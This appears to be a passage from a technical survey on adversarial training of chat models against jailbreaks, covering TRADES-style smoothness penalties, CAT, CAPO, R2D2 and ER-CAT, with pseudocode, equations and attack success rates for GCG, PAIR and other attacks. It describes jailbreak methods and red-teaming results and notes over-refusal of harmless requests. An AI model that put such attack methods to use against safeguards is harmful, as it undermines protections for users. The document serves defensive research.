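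The constant can come from the current model or from a frozen copy of the original. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* uses the current model as the clean side for labelled inputs and a fixed, ordinarily trained model for unlabelled ones. A frozen copy gives a target that does not change during training, and a developer can compute its outputs in advance if the answers are also fixed. But the model then has to match the original even where training should change its behaviour.

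### Memory for the vocabulary

The final sum in cross-entropy uses one probability per answer position, while the exact KL divergence uses the whole distribution at each position from both the clean and perturbed passes. For a batch of eight prompts with 200-token answers and a 128,000-token vocabulary, each set of distributions has about 205 million numbers, or 0.82 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The two sets together take 1.6 gigabytes, not counting the copies that the backward pass needs.

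Processing a few positions at a time reduces peak memory without changing the result. Another option is to keep the 100 most probable tokens on the clean prompt and merge all the others into a single outcome. Merging never raises the KL divergence, so this estimate can be too low, and it misses any shift of probability among the merged tokens. The log-ratio estimate requires storing only one probability per position, but it has higher variance and can be negative.

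### A complete training step

The pseudocode below adapts TRADES to a chat model. It samples answers from the current model, puts the clean output first in the divergence, and treats that output as a constant. It translates the objective directly, and no experiment has shown that it works.

```
take a batch of harmful prompts x, each with a refusal y
add a batch of harmless prompts x, each with a helpful answer y

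for each pair (x, y) in the combined batch:
    E ← token embeddings of x
    a ← answer sampled from model(E)              # no gradient
    P ← next-token distributions for (E, a)       # held constant

    δ ← small random vectors, one per prompt token
    repeat K times:
        Q ← next-token distributions for (E + δ, a)
        r ← sum over i of KL(P_i ‖ Q_i)
        g ← gradient of r with respect to δ
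        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        shorten any δ_j that is longer than ε

    Q ← next-token distributions for (E + δ, a)   # δ held constant
    penalty ← (sum over i of KL(P_i ‖ Q_i)) / length(a)
    clean   ← −log p(y | E) / length(y)
    loss    ← clean + β · penalty

update the weights once, using the average loss over the batch
```

With $K = 10$, each example needs ten forward and ten backward passes for the search, one of each for the penalty, one of each for the clean loss, and a forward pass for $P$. Generating $a$ takes more passes. If the developer used $y$ in place of $a$, the clean loss and $P$ could share a forward pass, but the estimate would no longer be unbiased.

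On harmful prompts alone, a model that refuses everything has a low clean loss and a penalty of zero, much like the constant classifier in the alternating-strip example. Adding harmless prompts paired with helpful answers prevents this trivial solution, because refusing those prompts raises the clean loss. When the harmless prompts are perturbed as well, the penalty also discourages the model from refusing them when their embeddings shift.

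### When the model refuses the clean prompt

A penalty on changes in the output is most useful when the clean output is already right. If the model refuses a harmful prompt, keeping its answer the same under perturbation means keeping the refusal. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, since role-play or a hypothetical scenario changes the wording of a request but not its harmful intent. The paper trains on 100 pairs, each consisting of a direct request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version of the same request, and tests on 100 other requests. The same reasoning applies even though the paper rewrites prompts instead of slightly shifting embeddings.

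For whole answers, it is possible to say how much protection a small divergence gives. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far the probability of any set of answers can change:

$$\big| \Pr(\text{harmful} \mid E) - \Pr(\text{harmful} \mid E + \delta) \big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}}$$

If the divergence between whole answers is at most 0.02 nats for every allowed perturbation, the probability of a harmful answer can rise by at most 0.10. A model that complies with 5% of attempts on the clean prompt would comply with at most 15% under attack. However, a low penalty during training does not guarantee this bound, because PGD may not find the worst perturbation.

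### When the model already complies

Now suppose that the model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.05 and complies with probability 0.95, both before and after the perturbation. The two distributions are identical, so the model is perfectly smooth even though it almost always gives the harmful answer. The penalty and its gradient are therefore both zero, and raising β makes no difference.

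If a model complies with a harmful prompt, only the clean loss can correct it, by training the model to refuse. As refusal becomes more likely on the clean prompt, the penalty can extend the change to nearby perturbations. Developers therefore still need to know which prompts the model should refuse. Similarly, if a model refuses a harmless question, the penalty by itself trains it to refuse that question under perturbation too.

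Using a frozen copy of the original model for the clean side of the penalty would make matters worse here. The clean loss would train the model to refuse, while the penalty would push it to comply with the perturbed prompt as the original does. Consistency training, which trains a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the clean one, can also preserve bad behaviour.

### When the alteration changes the request

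"How do I detect a forged signature?" and "How do I produce a forged signature?" differ by one word, but a model should answer the first and refuse the second. A penalty that covered this pair would create the same conflict as in the alternating-strip example.

Small perturbations rarely move a word's embedding as far as another word's, so this problem mostly arises with a large radius or with rewritten prompts. A perturbed embedding can still have a different meaning to the model without matching any word, and limiting the perturbation's norm does not rule this out. A developer who uses rewritten prompts has to check that each one still makes the same request as the original.

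*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) counts a larger divergence as a better result. It compares a model's output on ordinary text with its output on an adversarial sequence constructed to produce the same continuation. On this view, a model that gives the two inputs different outputs can tell them apart. TRADES, by contrast, assumes that the perturbed input should still get the same output. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the two prompts should get the same answer before counting either a high or a low divergence as robustness.

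### Divergence from the original model

Many methods for training chat models include a KL term meant to keep the fine-tuned model close to the original. This term, here called an anchor, compares the two models' outputs on the same prompt, whereas a smoothness penalty compares one model's outputs on two different prompts. The table shows three possible results of fine-tuning a hypothetical model that originally refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.95.

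| Refusal on clean prompt | Refusal on perturbed prompt | Smoothness penalty | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

An anchor on clean prompts therefore does not train the model to resist perturbations, nor does a smoothness penalty train it to preserve its original behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chat models, uses an anchor. According to Amini and colleagues, it prevents the model from over-optimising the reward and keeps its writing fluent.

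Adversarial training can include a loss that protects the model's answers to harmless prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) perturbs hidden layers on harmful prompts and adds a separate loss on harmless ones. For Llama 2, that loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the answers in the dataset. For Llama 3, it is the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original model, which the paper found better at preserving the abilities of more capable models. The paper suggests that a capable model can lose ability by imitating a dataset whose answers are worse than its own. CAPO also compares the trained model with a reference model.

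Defensive training changes a model's behaviour on harmless inputs if nothing restrains it. *RAISED* (2026), a study of defences against prompt injection, trained models on 5,000 examples with injected instructions, then measured their KL divergence from the original in both directions on harmless inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning and a preference-based method both shifted the output measurably after only 313 training steps on a small set of added weights. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, kept the model close to the original. *RAISED* cautions that these measurements do not establish that the shift made the models less useful.

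An anchor can preserve refusals without covering the whole vocabulary. In *Guardrails in Logit Space*, Bach and Tran (2026) penalised the squared change in the logits of a few tokens common in refusals, such as "I" and "cannot". They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 62.3% with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, but stayed at 0% when they anchored either of those tokens. In Llama 3, the rate rose from 12.7% to 47.3% without the anchor, while anchoring both tokens lowered it to 4.0%.

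Bach and Tran suggest that the method can therefore make a model safer than the original. Another possible explanation is that the anchor holds only the logits for "I" and "cannot" in place. If the other logits fall during fine-tuning, these two tokens become more probable, and the model may refuse more often. The training uses no perturbed prompts, so the result is evidence about preserving refusals through fine-tuning, not about resisting jailbreaks.

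A divergence in adversarial training can also compare distributions over training examples instead of model outputs. WARDEN, a method from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, gives more weight to the adversarial examples with the highest losses and uses a divergence to limit how far the weights can move from equal.

### The missing test against jailbreaks

No published experiment appears to have trained a generative language model with the TRADES loss and tested it against jailbreaks. There is therefore no direct evidence about which value of β a chat model needs, or whether the penalty works better than training on refusals at the perturbed input. One likely reason is that earlier work on adversarial training with embedding perturbations mostly used models such as BERT, as Xhonneux and colleagues note.

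The closest experiments each leave out at least one part of the combination.

| Method | Searches for a perturbation | Penalises output divergence | Tests jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speech-model training by Alexos and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| *At the Edge of Understanding* | No | No, it matches hidden features | Yes |

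*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* has the most similar loss, since it combines an embedding search with a divergence penalty. It tests whether the model still answers correctly when the prompt template changes. This robustness is useful, but the test includes no attempts to obtain a harmful answer. The paper also states that the consistency term acts on sampled pairs of prompts and does not certify the model's behaviour on all prompts.

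Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025), in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, tested PGD training against jailbreaks in models that take spoken questions and write answers. They searched for changes to the audio that made an agreeable answer more likely. They then trained the model with cross-entropy to refuse when given the altered audio, alternating with epochs of ordinary questions and helpful answers. They left out PGD's projection step because the changes were barely audible without it.

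Under their strongest attack, the larger model gave safe answers to 12.1% of harmful requests without safety training, 48.5% after ordinary safety training and 71.2% after adversarial training. The test had only 66 requests, so the last two figures correspond to 32 and 47 safe answers. The judge, another language model, detected 65% of the answers that people had labelled unsafe, so the true safety rates are probably lower. The gain over ordinary safety training is still large, and the share of relevant answers rose slightly, from 83% to 86%. These results support training on perturbed inputs, but the training did not use a divergence penalty.

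The mix of data also mattered a great deal. With 25,000 helpful examples instead of 160,000, the adversarially trained larger model gave safe answers to only 18.2% of requests. The smaller model's rate was highest, at 33.3%, with 50,000 examples and fell to 19.7% with the full set. A comparison of TRADES with another loss should therefore use the same harmless data for both, since changing the data can have a larger effect than changing the loss.

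*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) tested a matching loss on jailbreaks, but it matched the model's internal features. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, converted the activity for each prompt into 65,536 feature values. Training moved the features of successful jailbreak prompts towards the average features of unsuccessful ones. After one epoch, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 7% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 46%. Because the target always came from failed jailbreaks, this method avoids the problem of a clean model that already complies. The result suggests that matching can reduce jailbreaks, but a model that refused everything would also do well on this measure.

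The penalty that Fu and Wang added to CAT applies to the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values. It does not compare the model's outputs on clean and perturbed prompts.

Researchers could test this directly with existing methods by training one chat model several times on the same harmful and harmless prompts, with β at zero and at several higher values. They could also train a version on refusals at the same perturbed inputs, and another with random noise in place of PGD to show whether the search contributes anything. They would then test each model against suffix and rewriting attacks, and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because the attack success rate could also fall if a model simply refused more requests of every kind.

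## Training on embedding perturbations to resist jailbreaks

The main evidence that embedding perturbations help against jailbreaks comes from losses other than TRADES. These losses specify which answer the model should give under attack, whereas the TRADES penalty trains it to match its output on the unperturbed input. Xhonneux and colleagues established continuous adversarial training for chat models in 2024 with two methods, CAT and CAPO. They based CAT's loss on R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes.

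### R2D2's loss

Let $\hat{x}$ be a harmful prompt with an adversarial suffix, $y$ a refusal and $\hat{y}$ the harmful answer that the suffix is meant to produce. Mazeika and colleagues train the model to minimise

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid \hat{x}) \;-\; \log\big(1 - p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x})\big) \;+\; L_{\text{utility}}$$

The first term, the toward loss, falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the second, the away loss, falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The utility loss is cross-entropy on UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations, and keeps the model from learning to refuse everything.

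Because GCG is slow, Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved eight of them at each training step, running five GCG steps on each. Every 50 training steps, they restarted a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. They describe a run of 500 training steps. Xhonneux and colleagues assumed 2,000 steps with 32 harmful prompts in each when they compared computation, so their factor of 299 may overstate the saving.

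GCG succeeded against the finished model on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of ten on MT-Bench, a conversation test. Mazeika and colleagues compare this with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct and conclude that the model kept its general performance. But Zephyr, another chat model derived from Mistral 7B, is the closer comparison because they built R2D2 on its training code. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same test, Zephyr scored 7.28 and the R2D2 model scored 5.74.

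### CAT's three terms

CAT replaces the suffix with a perturbation $\delta$ of the prompt's token embeddings $E$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}} \Big[ -\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(y \mid E+\delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E+\delta) \Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}} \big[ -\log p_\theta(y \mid E) \big]$$

The search for $\delta$ targets $\hat{y}$. The refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that." Each batch of 64 examples has eight harmful prompts and 56 ordinary, unperturbed conversations from UltraChat.

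CAT's away loss has a different form from R2D2's. If a model has only two outputs, refusing and complying, and each loss has a weight of one-half, R2D2's toward and away losses together push the log-odds of refusing upwards with a strength of 0.40 when the perturbed model refuses with probability 0.60. At a refusal probability of 0.99, the push falls to 0.01. CAT's two losses push with a strength of 0.50 in both cases, because their sum is proportional to the log-odds and so has a constant slope. Without a limit, training would keep making the harmful answer less likely indefinitely.

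Xhonneux and colleagues saw this problem in early experiments, where the away loss came to dominate and models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set a cut-off for each loss, below which its gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its normal size. The usual cut-offs were 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss, which correspond to probabilities of 0.61 and 0.007. The formula printed in the paper instead shrinks the gradient above the cut-off. That would stop the model learning from its worst failures, and it contradicts the paper's description, so the inequality needs to be reversed when implementing CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried R2D2's away loss with embedding perturbations but could not find settings that made a model both resistant and somewhat useful.

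### How CAT differs from TRADES

CAT trains the model to give a specified correct answer under perturbation. If a model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.05 both with and without a perturbation, the TRADES penalty is zero, but CAT's toward loss is $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$, so training pushes the model to refuse. CAT can therefore correct a model that already complies, but unlike a smoothness penalty, it needs labelled harmful prompts.

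TRADES computes its clean loss and its penalty on the same input, whereas CAT computes its clean loss only on ordinary conversations. CAT has no term for the model's answer to an unperturbed harmful prompt. Such a term would be largely redundant, because the allowed perturbations include zero. If the model refuses under the worst perturbation, it should also refuse without one, provided the search comes close to the worst case.

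CAT has no term that keeps answers to ordinary prompts steady when their embeddings shift, so it is not a smoothness penalty. Its results provide little evidence about whether one would work.

### CAPO's preference loss

Methods for training on preferences take a prompt with a better and a worse answer and make the better one relatively more likely. CAPO adapts one of them, identity preference optimisation (IPO), by treating the refusal as the better answer and perturbing the prompt. It computes

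$$h = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid E+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid E)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid E)}$$

and minimises

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta_{\text{IPO}}}\Big)^2$$

Here $\theta_0$ is a frozen copy of the original model, which always receives the clean prompt. $h$ is the trained model's log-odds of refusing over complying under perturbation, minus the original model's log-odds on the clean prompt. The loss is smallest when this difference equals $1/(2\beta_{\text{IPO}})$, so a smaller $\beta_{\text{IPO}}$ sets a higher target. $\beta_{\text{IPO}}$ is unrelated to the penalty weight β in TRADES.

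With $\beta_{\text{IPO}} = 0.25$, the value for Gemma, the target is 2. Suppose the original model has only two possible outputs and refuses the clean prompt with probability 0.95, which is a log-odds of 2.94. If the perturbed model refuses with probability 0.60, its log-odds are 0.41, so $h$ is −2.54 and the loss is 20.6. The loss reaches zero at a log-odds of 4.94, or a refusal probability of 0.993. CAPO therefore trains the model to refuse more firmly under attack than the original model does on the clean prompt, while fully minimizing a TRADES penalty would only make the two refusal probabilities equal.

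However, the target depends on the original model. If that model refused with probability 0.05, the same calculation would give a target of only 0.28. CAPO would make such a model refuse more often, but the model would still comply most of the time unless the developer chose a smaller $\beta_{\text{IPO}}$.

CAPO uses no ordinary conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that IPO implicitly limits the KL divergence from the original model, which prevents a collapse into refusing everything. The frozen copy therefore keeps the trained model close to the original as well as supplying targets. They also tried giving the frozen copy the perturbed prompt, but this made training unstable with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a related loss. Their explanation is that the original model's probabilities on the clean prompt are already roughly what a developer wants.

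| Method | What the loss does at the perturbed input | What protects ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Matches the model's own clean output | Clean loss on the training inputs |
| R2D2 | Raises a refusal, lowers a harmful answer | Loss on ordinary conversations |
| CAT | Raises a refusal, lowers a harmful answer | Loss on ordinary conversations |
| CAPO | Raises refusal over compliance by a set margin above the frozen model | The frozen model |

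### Results on five chat models

Xhonneux and colleagues applied CAT to Gemma (2 billion parameters), Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion), and Mistral, Zephyr and Llama 2 (7 billion each). They applied CAPO to the two smallest. All training runs used ten search steps, LoRA on every linear layer, and model weights compressed to four bits each.

The tests used the first 40 requests from HarmBench's test set. The attacks included GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and an in-context attack that puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the harmful request. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points.

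| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 42 |
| Gemma, CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemma, CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 85 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Mistral | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 0 |
| Zephyr | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
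| Zephyr, CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Zephyr-based R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 40 or 60 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2, CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CAT lowered the average success rate across the five models from 60% to 7.5% for GCG and from 32% to 1.5% for AutoDAN. No training example contained a suffix or a rewritten prompt, so resistance to shifted embeddings carried over to written attacks.

PAIR's average success rate fell much less, from 49% to 28.5%, and the results varied greatly between models. CAT made no difference to PAIR on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral, where the attack still succeeded on 31 of 40 requests. On Zephyr, a fine-tuned version of Mistral, PAIR's successes fell from 35 requests to four. Zephyr's larger radius (0.075, compared with 0.05 for Mistral) may have contributed, but radius alone cannot explain the pattern, since Phi-3-mini had a larger radius than either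 and did not improve.

The evidence that CAT is more robust than R2D2 also comes mainly from PAIR. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 is 40% in the paper's text and 60% in its table, compared with 10% against CAT on Zephyr. (The table labels the Zephyr model CAPO, but the text and the list of training settings describe it as CAT.) Even if the 40% figure is correct, the difference between 16 successful requests and four is unlikely to be chance. R2D2 did better than CAT by two requests against GCG, the attack R2D2 was trained on.

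CAPO's best result was on Phi-3-mini, where GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR each failed on all 40 requests. Xhonneux and colleagues describe this as complete robustness to all the attacks they ran, but the in-context attack succeeded 17.5% of the time. An attack that fails on all 40 requests could also still have a true success rate of up to about 7%.

The researchers also tested the models with an adaptive attack built to defeat leading safety-trained models. It succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-mini and on none after CAT or CAPO training. They ran the attack with its published commands, so the result does not show how well the models would resist an attack tailored to this training.

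CAT modestly reduced general knowledge, lowering MMLU scores by between 0.2 points on Llama 2 and 3.6 points on Mistral and Zephyr. Conversational ability declined more, with Zephyr's MT-Bench score falling from 7.28 to 5.51, slightly below R2D2's 5.74. Most of the models still answered nearly all of a small set of harmless requests, but Phi-3-mini refused about a third of them after CAT.

### The same fine-tuning without perturbations

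Fine-tuning on refusals might by itself make a model safer. To check, Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's training without perturbing the embeddings. The figures are percentage-point changes from the original model in GCG's success rate and the MMLU score.

| Model | GCG, with perturbations | GCG, without | MMLU, with perturbations | MMLU, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −52.5 | −2.5 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
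| Phi-3-mini | −25 | +2.5 | −2.2 | −4.1 |

Without perturbations, the number of requests on which GCG succeeded rose or fell by only one. Another preference method, negative preference optimisation, did no better. This is the study's best evidence that the perturbations cause the resistance, since the prompts and answers stayed the same.

The experiment has no version with random noise, so it does not show that the PGD search is necessary, although image classifiers gained almost nothing from random noise. It also covers only CAPO and GCG, so the fall in PAIR's success rate and part of CAT's effect could in principle come from the fine-tuning.

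### Radius and preference target

Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with CAPO to see how the radius $\varepsilon$ and $\beta_{\text{IPO}}$ affect resistance and MMLU scores. They measured resistance by the GCG loss, which is the loss on the harmful answer after they ran GCG to lower it. A high value means the attack failed to make the answer likely.

As $\beta_{\text{IPO}}$ rose towards 0.5, the GCG loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8 and the MMLU score rose from about 0.25 to 0.38. The version with the most demanding target did no better than guessing, since MMLU questions have four options. The version with the least demanding target nearly matched the original model's 0.389.

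The radius had a wider effect. At one end of the range, the GCG loss was about 14.9 and the MMLU score was zero, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers. At the other end, the loss was near zero and the score was about 0.39. In the paper's main text, larger radii give more resistance and less usefulness, but the appendix has this reversed. The main text is almost certainly right, because training with a radius near zero is nearly the same as training without perturbations, which gave no resistance.

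Xhonneux and colleagues expect that a more thorough search over such settings would improve on their results.

### The correlation between continuous and discrete attacks

A suffix adds tokens and PAIR rewrites the whole prompt, so neither stays inside the small region that training covers. Xhonneux and colleagues confirmed that the protection is local by removing the limit on the perturbation's size. The loss on the harmful answer then fell to zero for every model, trained or not. This result also rules out the possibility that the trained models only seemed robust because training left the search for a perturbation without a usable gradient.

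The protection may carry over to written attacks because they have similar effects to embedding shifts deeper in the network. Both may move its internal activity towards states that normally precede compliance, and training could make refusal more stable against that movement, whatever causes it. This would explain why the protection extends beyond the radius, but the success rates cannot confirm it.

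Across versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, Xhonneux and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between the loss under an embedding attack and the loss under GCG, a discrete attack. They conclude that continuous attacks could substitute for discrete ones in training and perhaps in evaluation.

The paper does not report how many models the correlation covers, but a correlation of 0.99 with a p-value of 0.0075 implies four, if the researchers used the standard two-sided test. With four data points, that test's p-value is $1 - |r|$, so a p-value of 0.0075 means a correlation of 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99. With three points the p-value would be at least 0.06, and with five it would be at most about 0.002.

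All four started from the same model and used the same training method, but they differed in settings the researchers deliberately varied, sometimes to extremes. A few extreme cases can produce a high correlation by themselves. Both losses also measure how likely a gradient-based attack can make a given harmful answer. A correlation with PAIR would be harder to achieve and more informative. On Mistral, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5% while PAIR's stayed at 77.5%, so resistance to one written attack does not guarantee resistance to another.

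According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), training on continuous perturbations considerably improves resistance to discrete attacks. *MIXAT* adds continuous perturbations to rewritten prompts to cover more of the inputs an attacker might use.

### A theory based on linear transformers

Fu and Wang, in work presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tried to explain the carry-over mathematically. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Each prompt contains $N$ solved examples and one question:

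$$(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_N, y_N), x_q$$

Every answer is a linear function of its input, $y_i = w^\top x_i$, and the hidden vector $w$ changes from prompt to prompt. The model must infer $w$ from the examples in the prompt and predict the answer to $x_q$. The model is a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step, preceded by an embedding matrix $W^E$ that multiplies every input and plays the role of a language model's table of token embeddings.

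In training, an attacker shifts the embedding of each example by up to $\varepsilon$ to maximize the squared error. In testing, the attacker alters the last $M$ examples themselves, by up to $\rho$ each, before the model embeds them. These altered examples represent an adversarial suffix, so the set-up tests whether training on shifts in embedding space protects against changes in input space.

The exact training problem is too difficult to solve, so Fu and Wang minimised an upper limit on its loss. For the resulting model, they proved that the error under attack is at most of the order of

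$$\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4} \;+\; \text{constant}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The bound rises with the length of the suffix and the size of the attacker's changes, and it falls as the training radius $\varepsilon$ grows. This last relationship formalizes the claim that training on embeddings protects against written attacks.

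A one-dimensional case makes the mechanism easier to follow. If inputs have variance 1, the prompt has many examples and the embedding multiplies inputs by $s$, the formula for the trained model reduces to

$$\text{prediction} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \varepsilon^2} \times \text{correct answer}$$

With $s = 1$, training at a radius of 0 gives the correct answer, a radius of 1 gives half of it, and a radius of 3 gives a tenth. The same factor multiplies any error that an attacker introduces through the examples. Depending less on its prompt makes the model both more robust and less accurate. If the embedding matrix is held fixed, the model's prediction shrinks to zero as the radius grows, so the model becomes much like the constant classifier, which no perturbation can affect.

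The bound does not reflect this loss because its proof drops the term that rewards correct predictions. The remaining constant is twice the error of a model that always outputs zero. The bound can therefore show that an attacker's influence is limited, but not that the model remains useful.

The bound also depends on the embedding matrix that training produces. If training with a larger radius enlarged the embeddings in proportion, the bound would not fall. Miyato and colleagues had guarded against such growth by rescaling word embeddings. It does not seem to have occurred in the real language models that Fu and Wang trained, where the average singular value of the embedding matrix changed by less than 2%.

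### A regulariser for the embedding matrix

The bound suggests that the singular values should be neither very large nor very small. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 1 and a matrix has singular values 3 and 1, the sum of their fourth powers is 82 and the denominator is 2, so the ratio is 41. If both values are 2, the average is the same but the ratio is 32/17, or about 1.9.

Fu and Wang therefore proposed ER-CAT, which adds a regulariser, an extra loss term that grows with the spread of the singular values:

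$$L_{\text{CAT}} + \kappa \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma})^2$$

Here $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average and $\kappa$ sets the regulariser's strength. During training, the largest singular value fell and the smallest rose, as intended, but the researchers think the spread may not have shrunk enough.

They compared CAT and ER-CAT on six chat models, using 100 harmful requests and five answers to each attack prompt. The table gives average attack success rates for two of the six attacks. The win rate is against an older OpenAI model, judged by another language model and corrected for length. Each cell gives percentages for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order.

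| Model | GCG | PAIR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
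| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

A separate research group tested CAT on a larger set of requests and confirmed that its protection carries over to jailbreaks, this time including PAIR on every model. The group also found a much larger loss in performance than the MMLU scores had shown. The average win rate fell from about 83% to 47%, and Mistral's fell from 91% to 16%.

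Fu and Wang had already loosened the cut-offs to 1.0 and −3.0 because the original ones did too much damage. With the original cut-offs, Vicuna's win rate was 23.6%. The looser ones helped on four of the six models but lowered Llama 3.1's win rate from 52.5% to 45.7%.

An attacker can also try the same prompt again. When an attack counted as successful if at least one of five answers was harmful, GCG's success rate against Vicuna after CAT was 31% instead of 12.6%.

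ER-CAT's benefits over CAT vary by model. On Llama 2, GCG and PAIR succeeded less often with ER-CAT, and the win rate was almost the same. On Vicuna, ER-CAT kept far more usefulness, but PAIR succeeded twice as often. On Llama 3.1, ER-CAT's win rate was 16 points lower, and BEAST, a suffix attack like GCG, succeeded on 9.0% of attempts instead of 4.4%. Averaged over all six models, PAIR's success rate was the same for both methods, GCG's was about two points lower with ER-CAT, and the win rate was about three points higher.

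It is also doubtful that the regulariser caused these differences, because ER-CAT gave the loss on harmful prompts a weight of 0.1, whereas CAT used 0.5. Training less strongly towards refusal should by itself preserve more usefulness, as ER-CAT did on Vicuna and Mistral. Separating the effects of the two changes would require running CAT with a weight of 0.1 and no regulariser.

Varying $\kappa$ from 0.2 to 1.0 does not settle the matter either. Vicuna's win rate moved between 57% and 70% and GCG's success rate between 12% and 30%, with no consistent trend. Fu and Wang suggest that the optimiser, AdamW, cancels the effect of $\kappa$ by rescaling gradients. But AdamW rescales the total gradient for each weight, not each loss term's contribution, so the explanation works only if the regulariser already supplies most of the gradient for the embedding weights.

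### Short suffixes in training, long suffixes in attacks

A related result concerns training on written suffixes. In the experiments of Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, the question was whether a model must see long suffixes in training to resist them later. They used the same kind of linear transformer and appended altered examples to its prompt, $M_{\text{train}}$ of them in training and $M_{\text{test}}$ in testing. For prompts of $N$ examples, the part of their error bound that depends on suffix length is of the order of

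$$N^2 \cdot \frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}$$

For a given $N$, this part of the bound depends only on one ratio, the square root of the attack suffix's length divided by the length used in training. Doubling the training length therefore keeps the bound the same when the attacker's suffix is four times as long. For example, a model trained on suffixes of length 10 and attacked with length 30 has the same ratio as one trained on length 20 and attacked with length 120. The result assumes that suffixes are not much longer than the original prompt and that the attacker can change each added example by a large amount.

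Fu and colleagues trained five chat models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120. On every model, GCG's success rate rose with the ratio of the square root of the attack suffix's length to the training suffix's length, with correlations above 0.7 across 48 combinations of lengths. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success rates of suffix attacks by at least 30%, even when the attack suffixes were 120 tokens long.

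These results support training on short suffixes as a practical choice, but they are weaker evidence for the square root itself. Attack success naturally rises with the attacker's suffix length and falls with the length used in training, so it would probably also correlate with other ratios of the two lengths. The correlation was less consistent for suffix attacks not used in training. In some of those cases, training had reduced the success rate to nearly zero, which left little variation to explain.

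Training on longer suffixes did not consistently improve resistance to PAIR. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna was 84% without adversarial training, 53% after training on 5-token suffixes, 42% with 20 tokens and 55% with 50. Against Qwen2.5, it fell from 71% without adversarial training to 20% with 5 tokens and 26% with 50. Fu and colleagues infer that suffix attacks and other jailbreaks may work through different mechanisms.

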